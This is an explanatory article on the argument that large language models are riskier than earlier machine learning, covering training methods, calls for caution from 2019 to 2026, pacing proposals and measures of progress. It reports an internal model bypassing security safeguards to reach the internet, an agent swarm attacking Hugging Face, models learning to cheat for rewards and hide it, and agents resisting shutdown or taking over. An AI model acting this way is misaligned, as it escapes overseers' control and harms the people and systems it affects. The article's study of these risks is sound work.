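# Large language models and the argument from rapid progress: why they are held to be riskier than earlier machine learning

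## How do large language models differ from earlier machine learning?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2019, and most strongly in 2023 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments have argued that these models require more caution than earlier machine learning because their abilities grow faster than the methods for testing, understanding and controlling them. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much the new systems differ from the old ones.

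### Systems with one task

Machine learning programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Until the late 2010s, developers usually built each program for one job or a narrow family of jobs, such as filtering spam, recommending videos, playing Go or naming the object in a photograph. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues called the systems of the day "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

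Take the photographs. From 2010 an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gave every team the same collection of more than a million pictures from Flickr and other search engines. People had labelled each one by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The winner in 2012 was AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units of a network act on one another.) According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced it, the last layer is a "1000-way softmax". A picture goes in as a grid of numbers, the layers transform it, and out come 1,000 scores z, one per category, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

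p(category i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_1000)]

In training, software compares these probabilities with the human label and shifts every weight slightly to make the right label more probable. It then repeats this with the next batch of pictures.

Such a system can go wrong by mislabeling a picture, a failure that is easy to describe in advance. The error is a nuisance in a holiday album, but it could kill a patient if a hospital has retrained the network to read scans. The hospital knows what an error looks like, though, and can count errors on scans whose diagnosis is already known. That count may make the system look more reliable than it is, since, as Radford and colleagues pointed out, such networks are brittle when the data differ slightly from their training data. A system with one task can also affect a great many people, as a recommender system with a billion users does.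 Still, its failures stay within the use that somebody chose, so a network that misreads a scan won't produce a phishing email.

### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way without being trained specifically for any of these tasks.

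The first step in building a model like this is to cut text into tokens. A common word gets a token to itself, while a rare one falls into several pieces; GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then treats a text as a chain of predictions. If the tokens are s_1 to s_n, the probability of the whole text is the product

p(s_1, …, s_n) = p(s_1) × p(s_2 | s_1) × … × p(s_n | s_1, …, s_n−1)

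where each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. To produce text, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Mechanically, GPT-2 is also a classifier, with a softmax over 50,257 tokens where AlexNet has one over 1,000 categories. Unlike AlexNet, it takes its output back in as input, so a series of small classifications can produce an essay or a program. The training stage called pretraining also needs no human labels, because the text already shows which token comes next. Radford and colleagues could therefore train GPT-2 on about eight million web documents, far more than anyone would annotate by hand for a single task.

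A model trained to predict text can learn to translate because web pages contain translations. The GPT-2 paper prints several from its training data, including a news item that quotes a Canadian politician's post in French and follows it with "which translates as" and the English. A model that has learned some French will predict the words after that phrase better than one that has not. Similarly, learning some programming helps a model predict the code that follows a comment describing it, and learning some chemistry helps it predict the answers at the back of a chemistry textbook. The GPT-2 paper speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn such tasks in order to predict text better.

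Consider this prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue:

> Put "Water boils at 100 degrees" into French. Then write a line of Python that converts 100 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Then explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

A large language model can translate "water boils at 100 degrees" into French, write code to convert the temperature to Fahrenheit, and explain that water boils when its vapour pressure matches the air pressure. It does all three with one set of weights and the same operation, which is continuing the text it is given. With task-specific systems, a developer would need a translator, a code generator and a chemistry program, each with its own training data. The user of a language model specifies the task in ordinary words after training is over, so nobody can list in advance everything the model may turn out to do. The AI Now Institute,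 a policy research group, cites a 2022 definition of general-purpose AI that covers a system that does a range of tasks, "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained".

GPT-2 did most of this badly, but its successor GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did some of it well. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 each task purely as text, without changing its weights after pretraining. The usual method until then was fine-tuning, which meant retraining a model for each task on thousands of labelled examples or more. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone and 71.2% when the prompt also included some worked examples. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

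A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. It may continue the boiling-water prompt with another exercise instead of an answer, since worksheets are also common on the web. In instruction tuning, developers address this by continuing the training on requests paired with good answers, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a request. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With enough training on automatic checks, a model learns to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, and developers sell the result as a "reasoning" model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio,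 Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation at the time of use. A model can therefore gain abilities without a new round of pretraining.

The last step is to wrap the model in ordinary software that runs any command the model writes, adds the result to the text and asks for the next continuation. This loop turns the model into an agent, which works through many steps by itself using a browser, a command line or other tools. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) noted in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that GPT-4 was not built to act autonomously, yet people soon adapted it to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments. An error in a model's text does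 no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent may act on its own error, for example by deleting a file, before anyone can check it.

### Compute, benchmarks and the frontier

The sizes involved need a unit. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens: roughly two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction, and four more to work out how to change the weights. For a model of GPT-3's size and 300 billion tokens that gives 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers pay for such quantities because prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as models grow, a regularity that goes by the name of scaling laws. Building a leading system from scratch now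 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate of Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 report, which leaves few organisations able to do it. The most capable general models at a given date are the frontier models of that date. GPT-3 was one in 2020 and has long ceased to be.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The photograph competition was one. Its organisers kept the labels of the test pictures secret, and its usual score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose true label was not among a system's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, below the roughly 5% of a trained human. The organisers retired the classification track that year. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all do so well that their scores no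 longer distinguish them.

A benchmark of this sort tests more or less everything an image classifier does, but only a few of the endless tasks a language model can be given. A perfect score on trivia, for example, doesn't show whether the model can write malware. The model may also have seen the test questions during pretraining, since many of them are on the web. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlaps and either withheld the affected results or marked them with an asterisk.

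### What people worried about before

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI research, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Hawking and several thousand others signed it. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", but not for a halt. It referred to a consensus that AI research "is progressing steadily", which the institute's own notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), changed to "rapid progress".

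Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's (2016) companion article, which shares the letter's title, has two parts, a division that fits the AI risk writing of the time fairly well. The first part covers systems that existed or were in development, each built for a particular task and raising its own problems: job losses, surveillance and privacy, weapons that select targets, and self-driving cars. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark remarked that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved. Discrimination by algorithms is another present harm of this kind.

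The second part of the article is about machines that nobody had built. According to the article, an agent that pursues almost any goal does better if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it may resist people who want to shut it down or change its task. The article also discusses the "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of self-improvements, but quotes an expert panel of 2008–09 that was on the whole sceptical of it. Neither part covers much about systems that are already in use but have no particular job, and whose makers discover their abilities by trying them. The article treats speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and question answering as separate "component tasks".

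### The argument in five steps

Language models filled that gap, and by 2023, the year of a much-publicised open letter for a pause in training, a new argument had formed around them. Its proponents seldom set it out as a list. Put together from their texts, it runs:

1. Large language models gain abilities faster than earlier machine learning systems did.
2. These abilities are hard to foresee.
3. Some of them are dangerous.
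4. Safety research and oversight advance more slowly than the abilities do.
5. Therefore large language models call for more caution than earlier systems did.

Safety research here means work to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and be testable, though people disagree about what it includes.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* gives the fullest account of the pace of progress. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues estimated that investment in training the best models was growing by a factor of 3 each year, chip performance for the price by 1.4, and the efficiency of training algorithms by 2.5. If these factors multiply, effective training compute grows about tenfold a year. However, these rates measure inputs, and the paper doesn't compare them with rates for older systems. It also discusses "generalist AI systems" rather than language models in particular. *An Overview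 of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) comes closer to a comparison with the past, saying that capabilities are growing "at an unprecedented rate".

Step (2) appears almost verbatim in the 2023 paper: unforeseen capabilities "appear spontaneously, without explicit programming", and developers often discover them only after release. For step (3), the paper lists breaking into computer systems, large-scale persuasion, self-replication and help with making pandemic pathogens as dangerous abilities. For step (4), it estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It also gives a reason to expect the lag to persist: more computing power makes a model more capable, but does not by itself make it safe.

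Some writers explicitly make the "more than earlier systems" comparison in (5). Bengio and colleagues wanted the heaviest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and wanted regulators to spare "small, predictable AI models" needless paperwork. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, goes further, arguing that extreme risks are specific to frontier AI and arise from scaling, so frontier development should move to a secure international facility.

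The premises depend on one another. Fast progress would not be very worrying if tests and safeguards (such as refusal training, filters and monitoring) kept up with it, and a lag in testing would matter little if the untested abilities were harmless. The argument also needs an unnumbered premise, that the lag was smaller or did less damage with earlier systems. Each premise has to be checked against its own evidence, starting with speed, before the step to (5) can be judged.

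## Who called for caution, and for what reasons?

The argument grew out of calls for caution from people who feared different things and asked for different measures. Evidence that addresses one call may not bear on another, so it helps to know which premise each relied on.

### GPT-2 and the "stochastic parrots"

The earliest call for caution came from OpenAI, which announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and published a much smaller one. The company feared that software able to write coherent paragraphs on any subject would make it easy to produce fake news, send spam and impersonate people.

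In May OpenAI changed this into a "staged release", publishing progressively larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full model. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% of the size of the full model and the next about a quarter. In August OpenAI described what it had learned, and a newsletter item, *How to Share Dangerous AI*, lists the findings. OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect, but the company had found no malicious use of the versions already released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In November it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

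OpenAI was cautious because of the danger of misuse, and the speed of progress had little to do with it. But its staged release of GPT-2 was also meant to give people time to study one model before a stronger one came out, and most later calls for caution ask for time too. Some critics compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, an older tool for making fakes. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The lack of known misuse doesn't settle whether the caution was justified, since only weaker versions were in general circulation for most of the staged release. The five replications are more instructive, because they show that a developer that waits alone gains only the time its competitors need to catch up.

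The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made a different case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they presented in March 2021, the year after GPT-3 appeared. They objected to the size of the models. Building a large model takes a great deal of energy and money, and so much text that nobody can examine it for prejudice. The output is also so fluent that readers assume someone meant it. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wanted developers to weigh such drawbacks before building a model, and to choose and document training data instead of taking whatever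 the web offers.

These objections would have stood even if progress had stopped in 2021, and the translation error came from a system of the older, single-task kind. The paper became famous partly because of a dispute with Google, where Gebru co-led the Ethical AI team. The company asked her to retract the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She refused to do so without further discussion and said she might plan her departure. Google replied the next day that it was accepting her resignation.

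Later critics objected to calling language models parrots. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that the label describes only pretraining and ignores the later stages of training. Researchers also found that a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed its predicted moves accordingly. Defenders of the label reply that models often pass tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. The paper's practical case depends little on this dispute, because biased data and misplaced trust do harm whether or not a model understands anything.

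### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2015 letter, put out *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also recommended tracking large pools of computing power and holding independent audits before training. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

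This letter used nearly every part of the argument. It said that AI models were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", that companies were racing one another, and that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the models. It put the most emphasis on the lag in safety work, since a pause helps only if other work can catch up in the meantime.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of the field, did not sign. He was still at Google, and when he left at the start of May he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

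In interviews that week, Hinton gave two reasons. The first was that models such as GPT-4 held far more general knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested to him that their learning method might be better than the brain's. The second was that a thousand copies of a network can each study different data and then pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy knows what any of them has learned, while people have to teach one another slowly in words. This second point applies to every digital neural network, including AlexNet, but it becomes alarming only when the copies share general knowledge, so Hinton's case depends on breadth of knowledge as much as on speed. His case was also a forecast, and he had no test that showed when, or whether, the machines would overtake people.

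On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a 22-word statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement so that more people could agree to it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of the three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement makes no claim about the pace of progress and proposes no measures, so it supports only the premise that some abilities could be dangerous, and it gives no evidence for that premise.

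In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave reasons for caution in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the first version of a paper later published in *Science*. They first pointed to the speed of progress. GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, but four years later such systems wrote software. They also concluded that the companies could afford to make the biggest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, while Alphabet, Google's parent, held $113.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022.

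Bengio and colleagues argued for early preparation because, if advanced autonomous systems arrived now, nobody would know how to make them safe or test them. They noted that climate change had taken decades to gain recognition, and warned that for AI "decades could be too long". They asked governments to require registration of frontier systems and to be ready to license or halt the most capable ones, and asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Until laws existed, they wanted developers to publish "if-then commitments", each naming a dangerous ability and the precautions that would follow if tests found it. Such a commitment makes the argument a conditional rule rather than a forecast, because it burdens a developer little if the dangerous ability never appears.

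### Hype, motives and enforcement

Gebru and others said that the March letter amplified a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" at the expense of problems that AI already caused. They had particular reason to be annoyed, since the letter's first footnote cited their own paper, *Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence. Human Rights Watch made a similar complaint about the extinction statement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Bengio and colleagues wrote that this was "*not* a question of either/or", since audits and liability rules would help against both discrimination and catastrophe. These replies answer the complaint about priorities fairly well when one measure addresses both kinds of harm, but a ban on training beyond GPT-4 does nothing about a biased hiring program already in use. Answering the charge of hype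 requires evidence that the feared abilities exist, and there was little such evidence in 2023.

Others suspected the signatories' motives. A company gains customers and investors if the public believes its product is powerful enough to threaten humanity, and an established company may welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed the March letter while trailing OpenAI, and stood to gain if it stopped. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that summer. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement and went on building AI systems. The signatories' defenders can point to the professors among them, who had no such products to sell, and to Hinton, who had given up his post. Possible motives like these are a reason to discount what executives say about their own models, but not measurements that outsiders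 can repeat.

Critics objected on practical grounds that nobody could enforce a pause. Bill Gates, who signed the extinction statement but refused to sign the March letter, doubted that "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Altman thought it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued instead that a six-month pause was far too short, because making AI safe might take decades.

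The Future of Life Institute had proposed using training compute to define "more powerful than GPT-4". Inspectors could measure compute, but that does not settle who would inspect. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme with a narrower trigger. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the others, once notified, pause related work too. They analyse the danger, add precautions, and resume only when the model meets a safety threshold. The mildest version relies on public pressure and the strictest on law. Alaga and Schuett identified competition law as one obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. The scheme also fails if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

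No general pause followed. A year later the Future of Life Institute noted that companies had invested vast sums in larger systems, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The warnings did reach governments. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared the extinction statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". If-then commitments also spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls the first of its kind. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 frontier companies had committed to a plan of this kind.

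In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote this policy and withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new text, the company need not stop unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Sceptics had predicted roughly this in 2023. A company that makes such a promise alone will find it hard to keep while racing competitors, even if it wants to.

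### The companies' own staff

The month before, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive still complained that some of "the least sensible voices" had called for extreme actions in 2023 without evidence to justify them (Amodei, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

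By June, Amodei considered the evidence of the risks "undeniable". He mainly cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at attacking computer systems had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he expected biological risks to follow soon. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* accepted his view of the scale of the danger but not his reliance on democratic countries. The institute argued that a group of allies cannot manage a risk that large alone, and that the United Nations should begin work on verification before the next leap in capability.

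*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter dated 28 July. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, and they included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow beyond anyone's power to understand or control them. The signatories did not claim to know how large the acceleration would be.

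The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist. This was a smaller request than the demand to slow down described in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories took the enforcement objection seriously, conceding that a company or country under competitive pressure won't slow down alone and that nobody yet has the means to make everyone do so. Their request did not commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

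### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for the slowdown itself, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he read the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents as a warning about stronger swarms. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On the same day, Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported that researchers thought the leading companies were too intent on racing while safety fell behind.

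Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast".

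He also explained why he thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, and his objection was better than most made at the time. He argued that researchers could have done little with the extra months, because the models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively. Studying their alignment (how far their aims match those their makers intend) was like learning human psychology from bacteria, whereas the models of 2026 show the faults that researchers need to study. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he wanted done with the extra time: more careful operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and better testing.

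The objection is stronger for experiments on models than for institutions. A government could set up a register of large training runs, train inspectors or settle what competition law allows without having a deceptive model to study. Bengio and colleagues asked for several such measures in October 2023, but almost three years later the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* found that the tools were still missing.

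Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". President Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the plan would preserve American hegemony and exclude China from the governance of AI. The two governments whose consent mattered most both rejected a slowdown because each thought it would benefit the other.

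Alberto described public opinion as ranging from "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that the technology had to stop entirely. The first suspicion had some basis. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A warning about swarms that could seize the internet is an odd way to attract investors, but a warning about models too capable to release might work well.

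OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported. The company was responding to that specific failure. It had no agreement with competitors to pause, and no law required it to.

### Christiano's lectures

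In November Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on the dangers of advanced AI. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's preferences. He led safety work at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. He opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called his most important sentence.

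Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development follows the fastest and easiest path. He hoped the true figure was lower, because developers would not take that path, but thought it was still exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

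Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it had begun to automate mathematics. He argues that current training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also holds that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim at full control. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and oversight needed to slow down more sharply later.

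The coin-flip estimate, like any other number for this risk, is an opinion. Christiano said that no quantitative model exists and that history offers no set of comparable cases from which to take a frequency. A sceptic could accept every fact in the lectures and still say 2%, but the absence of a model is not evidence that the risk is small. The claims that AI speeds up AI research and that penalties for cheating teach concealment are more useful than the number, because others can check them.

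The same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the industry had to leave its default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### 30 November 2026

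On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, the two leading companies published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted federal law to require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit the pace of frontier development and the use of AI to improve AI. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, developers could not use a model to train its successors for 60 to 90 days after finishing it, and the government could halt a model too powerful to contain.

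Anthropic adopted a milder version. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the abilities of later ones, Business Standard reported, and it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. UA.News noted that smaller experiments continued during the delay, which makes up part of the lost time, and that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety and security work.

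Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for something else in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: limits, which could rise over time, on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Even a perfectly aligned system, they wrote, might be beyond control if it were far beyond understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold of ability, and the main measure of ability would be perplexity. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

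p(s_1, …, s_n)^(−1/n)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower value means better prediction.

A developer can easily compute perplexity and publish it, as OpenAI had begun to do. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so a speed limit based on it could miss large gains from the later stages of training, which might leave perplexity almost unchanged. OpenAI proposed to use it "alongside other evaluations", which would have to detect most of what perplexity does not capture.

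The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that neither Anthropic's strategy nor its standard of safety was good enough. Amodei defends building frontier models by arguing that a careful leader pulls its competitors towards better practice, which he calls a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that this also draws everyone into a race to superintelligence, which is not worthwhile if the "top" is itself "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field as well as giving Anthropic more influence. He answers that only law can bind all the companies, and the chances of such a law had improved since the September essay. The Business Times attributed the improvement to large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public worry about AI.

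## How fast have language models advanced, compared with earlier systems?

People who call for slower progress assume that the current pace is unusual. Machine learning had sometimes advanced surprisingly fast before language models became a concern, so testing that assumption requires comparing them with earlier systems.

### Photographs and board games

The ImageNet competition left the cleanest record of progress in earlier systems, because every team faced the same test. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet), 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015 (ResNet), according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. ResNet was the first to do better than a trained human. Between 2012 and 2015 the error rate halved about every 16 months. Russakovsky and colleagues note that the picture categories changed before 2012 but not afterwards, so the period when the error rate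 halved faster is also better measured.

Progress was uneven even within the contest. Some entrants also had to draw a box around the object they had named. By 2014, methods that had cut the error in naming by three-quarters had cut the error in this closely related task only from 42.5% to 25.3%.

Go programs improved faster still. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5-0. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4-1. Programmers had struggled with Go for decades because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, nobody could find good rules of thumb for judging a position. A program had to learn them. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself.

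In 2017 DeepMind applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, started with random moves and played superhuman chess within hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it beat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The training time is a little misleading, since DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips at once to produce the practice games. Still, a frontier language model takes months to train, so AlphaZero would refute the first premise if it meant that no earlier system had learned a hard skill so quickly.

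AlphaZero could learn this fast because a board game provides a perfect simulator, unlimited practice and an undisputed score. Few other tasks offer these conditions, and AI systems did not learn medicine or law at the same speed. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go.

### How long benchmarks lasted

Another measure of progress is how long a benchmark stays hard. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that three older benchmarks took several years to saturate: MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone conversations to transcribe) and ImageNet. It reports that three newer language benchmarks lasted about a year each: SQuAD (questions about short passages), GLUE (a collection of language tasks) and SuperGLUE (GLUE's harder successor).

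The creators of the language benchmark GLUE wrote in 2018 that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". Models saturated it within a year, and by the time Kiela and colleagues published *Dynabench* (2021), models also outscored humans on SuperGLUE. Pretraining explains much of the change, since the models that beat GLUE had already learned from other text before being trained on its tasks, whereas a digit classifier of the 1990s was trained from scratch.

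A benchmark can also be short-lived because programs start out close to the human score and need only a modest improvement to match it. Kiela and colleagues point to extensive evidence that programs that reached human scores did not have the human-level command of language those scores implied. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) observes that scores may also stagnate because researchers lose interest, so a benchmark that lasts for years was not necessarily hard. The lifespan of benchmarks did fall from several years to one, but this doesn't show that progress became five times faster.

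Models have also been approaching the limits of tests built for much stronger ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of problems that a model must answer at once, without writing out any intermediate steps. Using results up to April 2026, the test's makers made a median prediction that by 2028 models could solve problems that take a person more than 7 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes and came close to saturating the test. Its gains were especially clear on puzzles that need several steps of reasoning, including ARC-AGI-1 and 2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

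### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is useless for models that are much too weak or much too strong for it. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form it assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ability − difficulty)))

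where every model has one ability, every test item has one difficulty, and β sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. Software then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. No model has to take every test. GPT-4 and a model of 2026 may have almost no useful test in common, but a chain of models between them, each sharing some tests with the next, puts both on one scale.

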